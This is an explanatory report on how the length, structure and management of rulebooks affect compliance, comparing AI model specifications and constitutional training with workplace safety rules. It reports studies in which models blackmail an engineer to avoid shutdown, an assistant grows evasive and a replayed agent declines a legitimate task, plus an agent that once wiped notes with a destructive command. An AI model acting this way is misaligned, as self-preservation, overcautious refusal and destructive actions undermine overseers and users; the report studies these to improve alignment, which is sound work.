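| Method | What the developer prepares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Articles and stories about how the model should behave | A story in which an AI bookkeeper tells a client it doesn't know whether an expense is deductible |
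| Demonstrations | Conversations that contain a good reply | A user describes a mushroom and asks if it is edible, and the reply explains why a description isn't enough |
| Graded replies | Pairs of replies, with a verdict on which is better | The grader prefers "I can't find a source for that" to an invented reference |

Training on documents resembles the way a model first learns about the world, by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. Kutasov and colleagues found that models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from conversations containing the same information. They think conversations mainly teach a model how to use what it knows.

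Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe the grading process in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. A model writes two replies to a question, and a second model, the grader, chooses the one that better fits a written principle. The developer uses many of these choices to train a preference model, which can score any reply. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model so that its replies score higher.

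For each pair of replies, the grader in these experiments received one principle drawn at random from the list, so its task would have been no harder with a thousand principles than with ten. Kutasov and colleagues similarly divided the constitution into sections and generated training conversations from each. Eliav's models never followed all the rules in a prompt containing 120, but a developer may still be able to teach a model that many through training.

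A long specification could still cause problems. With 100,000 graded pairs, a developer can give 50 principles 2,000 pairs each, but 500 principles only 200 each. When two principles conflict, the grader's choice between similar replies will depend on which principle it happened to receive, so the data will train the model towards both choices. The trained model must also recognise which principle applies without a text to consult. The accumulation effect described earlier also applies, however the model learned the rules.

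### Fixed rules, defaults and judgement

OpenAI sorts most of the rules in its Model Spec by who can change them, as it explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

| Kind of guidance | Who can change it | Example | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Neither users nor developers | Don't help a user make a bomb | Prevents serious harm, but limits everyone's freedom, so OpenAI wants few of them |
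| User-level default | Users or developers, by explicit instruction | Be truthful and objective | People can see when the model departs from it |
| Guideline-level default | Users or developers, even by implication | Tone and style | People can predict the model's behaviour without writing instructions for everything |
| Decision rubric | Gives the model considerations to weigh | Prefer reversible actions when working as an agent | No mechanical rule would fit every case |

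The hard rules are mostly prohibitions. The Model Spec also includes short examples of good and bad replies to difficult requests, which show where a rule's boundary lies.

Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement. Most of *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes factors and priorities for Claude to weigh. The document also sets a few "hard constraints" on things Claude should never do, and defaults that operators can adjust. Anthropic compares this approach to trusting experienced senior professionals instead of giving them rigid checklists. It also tries to explain the rules it imposes, because it wants Claude to understand them and ideally agree with them.

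Anthropic accepts that relying on judgement comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". It thinks clear rules make most sense when mistakes would be very serious, when the model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. Hale and Borys reached a similar conclusion about firm limits in workplaces.

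OpenAI argues that even a highly capable model needs more than an instruction like "be helpful and safe", because people disagree about what is helpful and safe, and more intelligence doesn't settle which trade-offs to make. With only that instruction, the model would set the boundaries itself, and the public would have no written rule to criticise. OpenAI also says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously.

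Some rules become unnecessary as models improve. The Model Spec once advised models to show their working before giving the answer to a hard calculation, but newer models learned to do this through reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 removed outdated guidance for models that didn't reason before answering. The same update added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, so a specification doesn't necessarily get shorter as models improve.

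The two documents also show why word count is a poor measure of a specification's size. For example, Anthropic could double the length of its explanation of a hard constraint without adding any requirements for Claude to follow.

### One general principle or many specific ones

Kundu and colleagues asked whether a developer could replace a list of specific principles with a general one, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They wrote four specific principles against each of five traits, such as stating a desire for power or for self-preservation, and nine versions of the general principle. In one comparison, they used the same questions and pairs of replies for both sets of principles, so any difference between the resulting preference models had to come from the principles.

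The preference model trained on specific principles was somewhat better at rejecting statements that expressed the unwanted traits. The general principle did nearly as well for some traits but poorly for an AI's insistence on its own identity, where it led to the right choice only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to the good of humanity.

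The general principle had an advantage on harms that the specific principles didn't mention. Kundu and colleagues tested preference models on 500 pairs of replies where four crowdworkers had agreed which reply was less harmful. A model trained with the general principle on a broader set of questions picked the less harmful reply more often than one trained on people's judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

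The general principle worked well only in the largest preference models, which had 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Models with 52 billion or fewer were much worse at recognising the unwanted traits. How well such a principle works therefore depends on the ability of the model applying it, much as the effect of a goal like "use care to prevent injury" depends on the worker's experience.

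Kundu and colleagues also trained chat assistants with these preference models. An assistant trained on the general principle and on people's judgements of helpfulness was nearly as harmless as one trained on an earlier, more detailed constitution. Without the data on helpfulness, the assistant was rewarded only for following the general principle, which conflicted with being helpful, and it became evasive after about 250 steps of training. When asked whether it had a right to self-identity, for example, it recommended consulting human experts in ethics and philosophy.

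The main objection to a general principle is that the meaning of "best for humanity" depends on the model's interpretation. Kundu and colleagues expect that interpretation to reflect the cultures and languages in the training text, and warn that a model trained on such a principle may seem reliably harmless but fail in unpredictable ways. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that any resulting bias is hard to detect before people start using the model. Specific principles give developers finer control over particular harms.

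These 2023 results suggest that a capable model can behave well in many situations that no specific rule covers, and newer models may apply general principles better. The results don't show how compliance changes as a list grows, because the two sets of principles differed in content as well as number.

### Training on 58 principles or 15

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) came closer to varying the length of a specification. They trained one copy of a small model, based on Llama-3-8B, on 58 principles from an earlier Anthropic constitution, and another on 15 of those principles. They chose the 15 using a statistical method that removes principles that largely duplicate others. Both copies trained on the same 11,230 conversations.

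| Measure | Trained on 58 principles | Trained on 15 | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of comparisons won against the original model, over all 58 principles | 45.5% | 45.9% | – |
| Resisting attempts to trick it into breaking rules (higher is better) | 0.580 | 0.679 | 0.447 |
| Refusing harmful requests (higher is better) | 0.700 | 0.688 | 0.493 |
| Refusing harmless requests (lower is better) | 0.420 | 0.390 | 0.560 |

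The model trained on the shorter list did about as well overall as the one trained on the longer list, and it was better at resisting tricks. In each comparison in the first row, a grader read one principle and chose between a trained model's reply and the original model's. Both trained models won fewer than half of these comparisons. Judged by the principles, training had made the replies slightly worse on average, although it improved all three safety scores.

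Win rates varied widely between principles, which the averages do not show. The model trained on 15 principles won 63 per cent of comparisons on avoiding aggression but only 21 per cent on ethical sensitivity, both of which were among the 15. It also won 63 per cent on caution about medical advice, which was not among them, while the model trained on all 58 principles won 62 per cent. The subject of a principle therefore seems to have mattered more than whether the model was trained on it.

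Kyrychenko and colleagues found that the trained models did best on cautious, negatively worded principles and worst on broad, positive ones, such as being friendly or respecting human rights. They suggest that models follow clear prohibitions more easily because they can't adapt a principle to its context as people do. But all the training conversations came from a collection about harmlessness, which would teach caution better than friendliness whatever the wording. The grader was also a small model, and when it chose replies according to a principle, its choices matched people's preferences only 57.8 per cent of the time on average.

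The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the 15 principles were chosen deliberately and a random 15 might have done worse. The same conversations, if spread evenly, also provide about 750 examples per principle for the list of 15 but only about 190 for the list of 58. Each list had only one trained model, so some of the differences may come from chance variation between training runs. Still, the result suggests that a developer can sometimes remove many overlapping principles with little loss.

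### Training on reasons

A specification could be shorter if a model that understood the reason for one rule also behaved well in cases the rule didn't mention. Kutasov and colleagues tested something close to this on Claude Sonnet 4, using fictional dilemmas in which the model could achieve a goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across three such tests.

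| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well and discusses its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

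Thousands of examples of good behaviour had little effect on their own, even though the situations closely resembled the test. Adding reasons helped much more, and the difference remained when Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with equal numbers of examples.

The advice conversations achieved as much with about 1/28 of the text, even though the user faced the dilemma in them, not the AI. The model trained on them also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test hadn't reduced misbehaviour on separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the original test could have wrongly concluded that such training had solved the problem.

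It is less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference. To produce the advice conversations, Claude drafted each reply, compared it with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote it. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, almost as high as with no extra training. Rewriting probably improved the reasoning, but it may also have changed the advice or its tone. The researchers also didn't compare a specification that explains its rules with one that only states them.

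In a separate experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they hadn't just memorised the text. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of training on such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

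Even so, the models sometimes gave one answer when asked what Claude believes and another when asked what they themselves believe. They had apparently learned some of the constitution as facts about a character called Claude without fully adopting that character's views. A worker can likewise describe the company's safety policy accurately but not think of it as their own.

Training on cases like the test also transferred poorly in a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very different from those in its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic hadn't trained on such dilemmas. If training generalizes this narrowly, developers would need more rules and examples to cover the same range of situations.

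### How well models follow their specifications

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. They identified 225 important clauses and used 596 short conversations to test them. In one conversation, a developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and the user then asks for three. The correct reply is one haiku, because the developer's instruction outranks the user's.

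GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, using the Model Spec and a note on what compliance meant in that conversation. A reply passed if its median score was 6 or 7.

| Model | Replies that passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Newer models did better than GPT-4o, but the scores didn't keep rising after GPT-5 Thinking. With 596 conversations, the difference between 89 and 87 per cent could easily be due to chance. The figures predate GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026.

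These scores are close to per-rule compliance, because each conversation tests one main clause. Real replies may often involve several clauses at once, such as those on truthfulness, tone and the user's instructions. A model that followed each clause 87 per cent of the time would satisfy five at once only about half the time, if failures were independent.

The conversations were also simple, everyday ones. Judges objected to replies far more often when researchers designed requests to set principles against each other, as in the stress tests by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't weight clauses by importance or by how often they matter in practice. The grader was an OpenAI model, and it gave OpenAI's model the highest score.

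Some of the shortfall is deliberate. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe how it expects its models to behave up to three months later, so current models may not yet be trained to follow a new rule. Older models also did worse partly because Guo and Wolfe judged them against rules that OpenAI wrote after training them. Measured compliance can therefore fall for a while when a specification gains rules, even if the model follows the old rules as well as before.

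OpenAI gives other reasons why models fall short. Training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, it can't cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. A longer specification could add situations that training doesn't cover, but scores for a single specification can't show whether it does.

### Testing the effect of length

None of these studies varied only the length of a specification. Cost may be one reason, since testing a new specification means training another model, as Kyrychenko and colleagues point out.

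A suitable experiment could start with ten core rules that are easy to check. Researchers would write specifications of 10, 30, 100 and 300 rules, all containing those ten, and train several copies of a model at each length. For each copy, they would draw the added rules at random from a large pool of compatible ones, so that a few unusually difficult rules couldn't determine the result. They would then test every copy on new questions about the core rules.

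The experiment would need two versions, because the amount of training for each rule also matters. One would give every model the same total number of examples, and the other would give every rule the same number.

| Rules in the specification | Version 1: examples per rule, from a total of 30,000 | Version 2: total examples, at 300 per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
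| 100 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 300 | 100 | 90,000 |

If compliance with the core rules fell only in the first version, the likely cause would be too little training on each rule, which a developer could fix with more examples. If it fell in both versions, that would suggest that the added rules interfere with the old ones or make it harder for the model to recognise which rule applies. If it held steady in both, length alone would probably not be a problem up to 300 rules of that kind.

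Researchers could also put each specification in the original model's system prompt and ask the same questions. This would show directly whether adding rules reduces compliance less when a model learns the rules in training than when it reads them in the prompt.

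## Retiring, merging and ranking rules

Employers and operators have to manage their rulebooks without waiting for an experiment on length. They can withdraw rules that do no good, combine rules that overlap, or mark a few as more important than the rest. Researchers have tested versions of these practices, mostly on a small scale.

### Rule management as a cycle

Rule management is the continuing work of writing, approving, teaching, monitoring, revising and withdrawing rules. In their 2003 study of the railways, Hale and colleagues were surprised to find so little written about how to do this well. They listed the main tasks as deciding which rules an organisation needs, writing them, communicating them and making sure they stay appropriate.

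Hale and Borys later proposed a framework centred on monitoring and adapting rules. Workers would regularly discuss the rules with their immediate supervisors, who would take problems to technical, safety and legal experts. Hale and Borys presented the framework as one that still needed testing in the field.

The table applies this cycle to the hotel's rule about prices.

| Step | Question | For the hotel's model |
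|---|---|---|
| Decide | Does the problem need a rule? | The model has quoted wrong prices, and better software wouldn't prevent it |
| Write | What exactly should happen? | "Check the booking system before quoting a price" |
| Teach | Does the rule reach whoever must follow it? | Add the line to the system prompt |
| Monitor | Is the rule followed, and does it help? | Count wrong prices in a sample of chats each month |
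| Revise or withdraw | Is the rule still worth keeping? | Test a new version of the model without the line |

Organisations seem to neglect the last two steps most. Staff at the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths described its safety programmes as "launch and leave", because the company introduced them but never evaluated them. The mine that Provan visited counted its hazard cards but didn't check whether they named any hazards.

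Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, has a flow chart for reviewing its rules. The FCA sets outcomes and measures for a new rule, then monitors the results. If the results suggest a problem, it can assess the evidence and then issue guidance or start to change or revoke the rule. An organisation that decides in advance what a rule should achieve can later tell whether the rule has failed. But the FCA assesses the evidence only if its other priorities allow, so a mildly harmful rule could survive for years.

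### Supermarkets that dropped their own safety rules

*The Woolworths Project* (Oberg, 2017) describes a year-long trial in 30 Woolworths stores in Queensland. Twenty stores could drop every safety rule and procedure that the law didn't require. Ten of these also held three workshops for their managers and had help managing the change.

| Ten stores in each group | Company safety rules | Workshops | Lost-time injuries compared with the year before |
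|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Kept | No | No significant fall reported |
| Local ownership | Withdrawn | No | No significant fall reported |
| Ownership and engagement | Withdrawn | Yes | Significant fall (p = 0.03) |

Before the trial, each store received a monthly "safety pack" of checklists, team talks and legally required tasks such as fire drills. Nineteen of the 20 stores stopped using it. Most of their managers said they spent less time chasing signatures and more time talking to staff about safety. Staff in these stores also rated their managers more highly than staff in the control stores did.

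Injuries fell significantly only in stores that also held workshops, so the trial doesn't show that withdrawing rules made anyone safer. Oberg thinks attention from the researchers is unlikely to have caused the fall, because all 30 stores had the same surveys and observations. But the stores where injuries fell received extra attention through the workshops. Each group's stores were also mostly in one part of greater Brisbane, so local differences could have affected the result.

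Withdrawing the rules caused no reported rise in injuries, which is somewhat reassuring. But ten stores have few serious injuries in a year, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate increase. It also didn't measure compliance with the remaining legal rules, so it doesn't show whether people follow a shorter rulebook more closely. Woolworths funded Oberg's scholarship, and two of the researchers who helped coin the term "safety clutter" supervised the work.

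### Banning a safety card

*Should We Cut the Cards?* (Havinga, Shire and Rae, 2022) examines a single rule more closely. Workers on an Australian construction project had to fill in a card about hazards before starting a task. Managers first enforced the rule, then made the cards optional, banned them, and made them optional again. The site had 30 to 40 workers on a typical day.

| Phase | Cards completed |
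|---|---|
| Before the trial | About 100 a month |
| Enforced | 101 a day |
| Optional | 8.7 a day |
| Banned | None reported, although a researcher found two cases |
| Optional again | 11.0 a day |

Before the trial, a strict reading of the policy would have required over 2,000 cards a month, and by that measure compliance was below 5 per cent. Enforcement raised the number of cards almost to the agreed target of three per worker per day. If each card took five minutes, workers across the site spent a total of more than eight hours a day on them.

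The researchers watched for signs that people were paying attention to hazards, equipment and each other, and found no evidence that the cards helped. Many workers filled them in before reaching the site. One had completed a whole booklet in advance, and cards with future dates lay around the canteen. Workers often said the cards were useful for other people or for riskier jobs, but people doing those jobs didn't find them useful either.

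The trial shows that compliance with a rule can rise about twentyfold with no visible effect on safety. But it covered only one site, and it was too small to detect a change in accidents and too short to test whether the cards gradually taught people about hazards. Still, a company can copy the method cheaply by suspending a doubtful rule for a few weeks and watching how the work changes.

Withdrawing a rule that nobody uses saves little. Hale and colleagues report that British government reviews in 2010 and 2011 proposed repealing some safety regulations, but mostly old, forgotten ones whose removal would not have reduced the burden much.

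### Replaying an agent's old mistakes

Rules for agents are easier to test because an operator can give an agent the same task with and without a rule. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, ran such tests in a private collection of files for job applications, language study and paperwork, which three AI agent tools edited every day. When an agent made a mistake that might recur, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added either a written rule or software that checked or blocked the agent's actions.

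For each of the five fixes in the test, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi copied the files as they were just before the fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then attempted the original task three times without the fix and three times with it.

| Old mistake | Fix | Recurred without the fix | Recurred with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving outdated counts in documents | Software check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later one had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
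| Using a forbidden dash in a cover letter | Software check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping unsaved notes with a destructive command | Software block | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | No result | No result |

Three of the five mistakes didn't recur even without their fixes, but only the test about reversed decisions checked whether a written rule was still necessary. In that test, the model read the latest entry first without being told to. In the cover letter test, a written ban on the dash stayed in place throughout, and only the software check changed. In the third test, no agent tried the destructive command, so the results can't show what would happen if one did.

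The test of the time-estimate rule produced no result because another rule, which told agents to put off inessential work when a deadline was near, interfered. The copied files contained old deadlines that now looked urgent, so the model declined the task. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted it and overestimated the time in two of three runs, both with and without the time-estimate rule. That rule may never have worked, which would justify withdrawing it as much as an improvement in the model would.

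Three runs are very few, since a mistake that happens half the time would be absent from all three about one time in eight. The original mistakes also involved different models, so their absence from the replay doesn't necessarily mean newer models have improved.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model's behavior led to each rule and rerunning the original task without the rule whenever the model changes. The study's 30 main sessions took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. The method is a practical way to review ordinary rules, but it has two limitations.

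Two rules can prevent the same mistake, as with the hotel's rules about room numbers and other guests. The hotel should therefore delete one rule at a time and repeat the tests after each deletion.

Replays are also poor at detecting rare failures. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 chats, the hotel would need about 3,000 chats without one. A few replays without a failure are therefore not enough evidence to withdraw a rule that prevents a rare but serious harm.

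Some rules need correcting because the facts they mention have changed. Outdated documents accounted for 48 of the 118 failures that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded, although audits on a single day found 35 of those. A model can help look for outdated statements. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 audited the files, it found about half of 47 known ones on average, and at least 93 per cent of what it reported was correct.

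It also found 80 per cent of the errors that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had planted for the test. An operator who checked an audit only with planted errors would therefore overestimate how many real errors it finds. Nine audits by three models all missed the same 12 real errors.

### Limiting the size of the main file

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also tried a size limit. Agents read the main rule file at the start of every session, and it had nearly quadrupled in length in two weeks. A software check then began rejecting versions that were too long.

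| | Start | Peak | Day 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule file | 916 words | 3,543 words (day 14) | 1,435 words |
| All rule text | 4,921 words | 17,366 words (day 18) | 15,122 words |

The main file shrank at once, but the total kept growing because rules moved into files that agents read only for particular tasks or folders. On day 20, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi merged and shortened rules by hand, which cut the total by 32 per cent. The total then grew by 27 per cent in three weeks.

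Moving rules elsewhere may still help, because an agent that opens the right file sees fewer rules that don't apply. But an agent that doesn't open that file misses the rules in it, and the owner has more files to keep consistent. The study didn't measure whether compliance changed after the limit.

Dutch safety law went through something similar. According to Hale and colleagues, the government asked employers' federations, unions and professional bodies to write detailed rules for their own industries, and promised to repeal most of its own once these were in place. Hale and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem of having too many rules. If the government doesn't specify an action, a company or worker still has to decide what to do, so cutting rules from the law can lead companies to add more to their own manuals.

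Oberg also advised Woolworths to move some rules out of its safety pack. Store managers would cover the legal and administrative items in an audit they already carried out, leaving the pack for team discussions. A limit on one document is therefore useful if it makes that document easier to use, but it shouldn't count as evidence that an organisation has fewer rules.

### Recording the reason for a rule

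Chakrabarti tested whether recorded reasons make it easier to prune rules, using models that maintained lists of instructions. Each trial had two or three hidden rules, such as using a word exactly five times. One model used the list to do a task, and a program checked its answer against some of the hidden rules. Another model, the maintainer, received only vague complaints, such as that a reply had the wrong number of sentences, and then added or deleted instructions.

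In some trials, the maintainer attached a note to each instruction. The note recorded the failure that had prompted the instruction, the suspected cause and what had happened since. The model answering the task never saw the notes.

After 51 rounds, the lists without notes were 211.3 per cent longer than the benchmark's own set of instructions, while those with notes were 1.4 per cent longer. If the benchmark used two instructions, the lists would have about six without notes and two with them. Replies satisfied 44 per cent of the hidden rules in both cases, so the extra instructions did not improve compliance.

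The experiment favoured notes because each round had a new maintainer with no memory of earlier rounds, whereas programmers and safety managers usually remember something. The hidden rules also never changed, and the maintainer received feedback every round. Even with notes, the lists satisfied far fewer of the hidden rules than the benchmark's own instructions, which satisfied 85.6 per cent. Notes helped the maintainer delete useless instructions but not find all the right ones.

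A shorter experiment shows that a small rulebook isn't necessarily a good one. Maintainers that read notes from unrelated trials shortened their lists about as much as those that read notes from their own trials, but the share of hidden rules their replies satisfied was 5.1 percentage points lower. The irrelevant notes apparently led them to delete useful instructions.

More capable maintainers also wrote longer lists when they had no notes. After 15 rounds, the weakest maintainer's lists were 68 per cent longer than the benchmark's, and the strongest maintainer's were 572 per cent longer. An operator who lets a better model manage the rule file may therefore need recorded reasons more than one who uses a weaker model.

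### Pruning real rule files

Chakrabarti then tried pruning rule files from 11 real software projects whose programmers had made wholesale cuts to them. Using only each project's history from before the cuts, a model wrote notes reconstructing the reasons for the instructions. Another model used these notes to prune the original file, and a third version was pruned without notes. Two models judged compliance on 680 pairs of tasks and instructions.

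| Version of the rule file | Average number of instructions | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Before the programmers' cuts | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the programmers' cuts | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| After pruning without notes | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| After pruning with notes | 92.4 | 44.2% |

Removing three-quarters of the instructions lowered compliance by about 4.5 percentage points. If length were the main cause of low compliance, such a large cut should have raised it. Pruning with notes gave the best result but removed only 17 per cent of the instructions.

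The 2-point gain over the original file is weak evidence that pruning improves compliance, because Chakrabarti's reported significance tests compare the informed version with the other two shortened ones, not with the original. Oddly, deleting about seven instructions without notes did as much harm as the programmers' deletion of 84. The pruning may have removed some important instructions, or the scores may be noisy, since each version was tested once.

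Programmers seem to regret cutting some instructions in wholesale rewrites. Of the instructions they added back to a file, 60 per cent had been removed in a rewrite. Files that recorded at least one reason were a third less likely to be rewritten, after allowing for size and age, though their owners may simply have been more careful.

Chakrabarti warns that automatic pruning will sometimes delete instructions that are still needed, and advises keeping a person involved and exempting instructions relevant to safety. The experiments didn't cover rules that seldom apply, which include many safety rules.

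Recording the reasons for rules should work well in workplaces too, although this evidence comes from models. UNC School of Government's *Green Tape in Organizations* advises managers to write rules down because this makes them examine their logic and lets other people comment, and the same argument applies to writing down reasons.

Provan suggests asking what a safety practice contributes, how anyone knows it is working, and whether everyone involved agrees. Written answers would help later managers, but they wouldn't remove the fear of blame that stops people from scrapping many useless forms.

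### Merging and rewriting rules

An operator can also keep every rule and improve how the list is written. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite lists of eight to twenty instructions as numbered checklists. The model grouped the instructions by type, merged those that overlapped and added a note about which should take priority when two conflicted. It wasn't allowed to drop any. An operator has to do this only once for each list.

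| Model following the list | Compliance with twenty instructions | After reordering only | After the rewrite | Average change for eight to twenty instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 20.4% | 21.4% | 32.2% | +11.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3% | 46.3% | 50.3% | +3.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.7% | 50.1% | 56.0% | −1.2 points (possibly chance) |

The weakest model gained the most, and the strongest gained nothing. A smaller test of nine models found the same pattern, with changes of +4 points for GPT-5.5, −1 for the largest Gemini model and −2 for Claude Opus. Anand and Chattaraj suggest that strong models already work out how the instructions fit together.

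We can't attribute the gains to merging alone, because the rewrite also added priorities and a final reminder to verify every item, and the experiment didn't test these changes separately. Padding the list with extra words or sorting it by type did little for the two weaker models, so neither explains their improvement. Sorting the twenty instructions lowered Sonnet's compliance by more than 12 points, which is a good reason to test a tidier prompt before using it.

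Even after the rewrite, GPT-5-mini broke about two-thirds of the instructions. Some of those failures were unavoidable, because the rewrite kept pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy together. Anand and Chattaraj propose a version that would drop the less important instruction in each such pair and tell the operator. They didn't compare the rewrite with a competent person's prompt, so an operator who already has a good prompt may gain less from it.

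Merging rules helps people in a different way, by leaving them fewer separate rules to find and learn. But it doesn't reduce the work if the merged rule keeps all the original duties, and it can make rules more complicated. The restaurants in Santa Monica were more likely to break rules that had several parts.

Removing true duplicates is safer because it leaves the duties unchanged and prevents the copies from becoming inconsistent. This probably holds for specifications too, since the small model trained on 15 principles did about as well as the one trained on 58.

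### Life-saving rules

Organisations can also keep a long rulebook but tell people which rules matter most. Many oil and gas companies have a short list of life-saving rules for activities such as driving, working at height and entering confined spaces. The industry's international association, IOGP, has promoted a shared list of nine since 2018.

Rules on such a list have to be specific. The Campbell Institute's *Life-Saving Safety Rules* (2017) says companies can't enforce a rule like "act safely" consistently. It advises managers to talk through possible breaches in advance and agree on what "zero tolerance" would mean in each. Aubrey Daniels International's *Ensuring Lifesaving Rules Really Save Lives* adds that workers must feel able to stop work when one of these rules is difficult to follow, and that managers need to reward them for stopping because production pressure discourages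 it.

These demands limit how long the list can be. Hale and colleagues observe that very few "golden rules" have no exceptions. A list of fifty would almost certainly include rules that workers sometimes had good reason to break. Managers would then have to punish sensible behaviour or stop enforcing the list strictly.

It is difficult to show that a list saves lives. Companies tend to choose rules that would have prevented past deaths, so many of those deaths are likely to have involved breaches of them. A single company also has too few deaths for a simple before-and-after comparison. A company that averages four deaths a year would have two or fewer in about one year in four by chance alone. If it introduced a list just before such a year, the list would seem to have at least halved deaths.

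Safety staff don't agree about what works either. Provan asked a company's safety team of about 150 to rate how much some 25 practices, including life-saving rules, reduced risk. More than half of the practices were rated neutral, though Provan doesn't say how life-saving rules scored. Better evidence would come from introducing a list of such rules at different sites at different times and comparing serious near misses as well as deaths.

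The main objection to a short list is that it makes every other rule seem less important. A worker who could lose their job for breaking one of nine rules may conclude that the hundreds of others are optional. A list based on past deaths could also omit precautions, such as testing flammable gas detectors, that guard against rare disasters.

But workers already rank rules when they lack the time or patience to follow them all, and they may rank them by effort instead of danger. Hale, Borys and Adams (2011) point out in *Regulatory Overload* that a warning about a minor risk can distract people from more important warnings, so a rule that looks useful by itself may increase the overall risk. They also cite research suggesting that the volume of rules in nuclear power and on the railways made the rules less effective. If so, demoting minor rules could be beneficial. A company can find out by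 measuring compliance with a few unlisted rules before and after it introduces the list.

Ranking rules carries over from workplaces to models most clearly when rules conflict, because the ranking determines which one the model should follow. Hard constraints in model specifications work partly this way. The effect of ranking is less clear when the rules are compatible but too numerous for the model to follow reliably. The model might keep following the rules marked as important, or it might treat the rest as less binding, as a worker could.

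A small change to Eliav's essay experiment could test this. Compliance with its five fixed rules collapsed once there were 80 rules in total, but the prompts didn't mark those five as more important. Researchers could label the five as top priority in half of the prompts, then score compliance with those five and with the other rules. If compliance rose for the five and fell for the others, the label would have shifted failures to the other rules without preventing them. That could still be worthwhile for an operator whose five most important rules prevent serious harm.

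## Exceptions, user involvement, testing and enforcement

Even a short, well-organised rulebook contains rules that don't fit every situation. Organisations can prepare for this by stating when people may depart from a rule, asking the people who follow the rules to help write them, and testing drafts before issuing them. They can also rely less on written rules by using equipment or software that prevents breaches.

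### Permission to depart from a rule

Hale and Borys want organisations to anticipate when workers will need to vary a procedure, and to give those workers the authority and a system for doing so. *Improving the Management and Use of Operating Instructions for Process Safety* (Lindgren, 2022) includes this among the nine steps it takes from their framework.

Some laws already contain such a system. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, an American pilot may deviate from any rule in the same part of the regulations "to the extent required to meet that emergency", according to eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*. The pilot must then send a written report if the aviation authority asks for one.

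American nuclear plants once had no such permission. The country's nuclear regulator, the NRC (1982), proposed granting it and gave an example from the Three Mile Island accident. Operators needed to shut off certain tanks while the pressure was still high, to keep nitrogen out of the reactor core. The plant's technical specifications prohibited this because nobody had foreseen the need during licensing. The NRC added that emergency procedures could conflict if several pieces of equipment failed at once, and that a routine test falling due in an emergency could distract the crew.

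The proposal sets out who may depart from a rule, when, and what must happen next. A hotel could write something similar for its model. For example, the model might have a rule against discussing other guests, and a guest might write that someone in the next room is calling for help and ask who is staying there.

| | The NRC's proposal | A version for the hotel's model |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The public needs immediate protection, and no permitted action would obviously protect it as well | Someone may be in immediate danger, and following a rule would delay help |
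| Who decides | The operator, with a licensed senior operator's agreement | Staff, to whom the model passes the chat at once |
| Reporting | Telephone the NRC beforehand if there is time, or as soon as possible afterwards | Flag the chat for the manager |
| Review | The NRC penalises only unreasonable decisions | The manager decides whether the rule needs changing |

The NRC chose not to require its own staff's approval, since there might not be time to get it and requiring it would shift responsibility for safety away from the plant. The proposal became a regulation, according to NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants*, which also describes a separate route for cases that aren't emergencies. Under that route, the NRC can decide not to enforce a requirement if enforcing it would cause an unnecessary shutdown with no benefit to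 health and safety.

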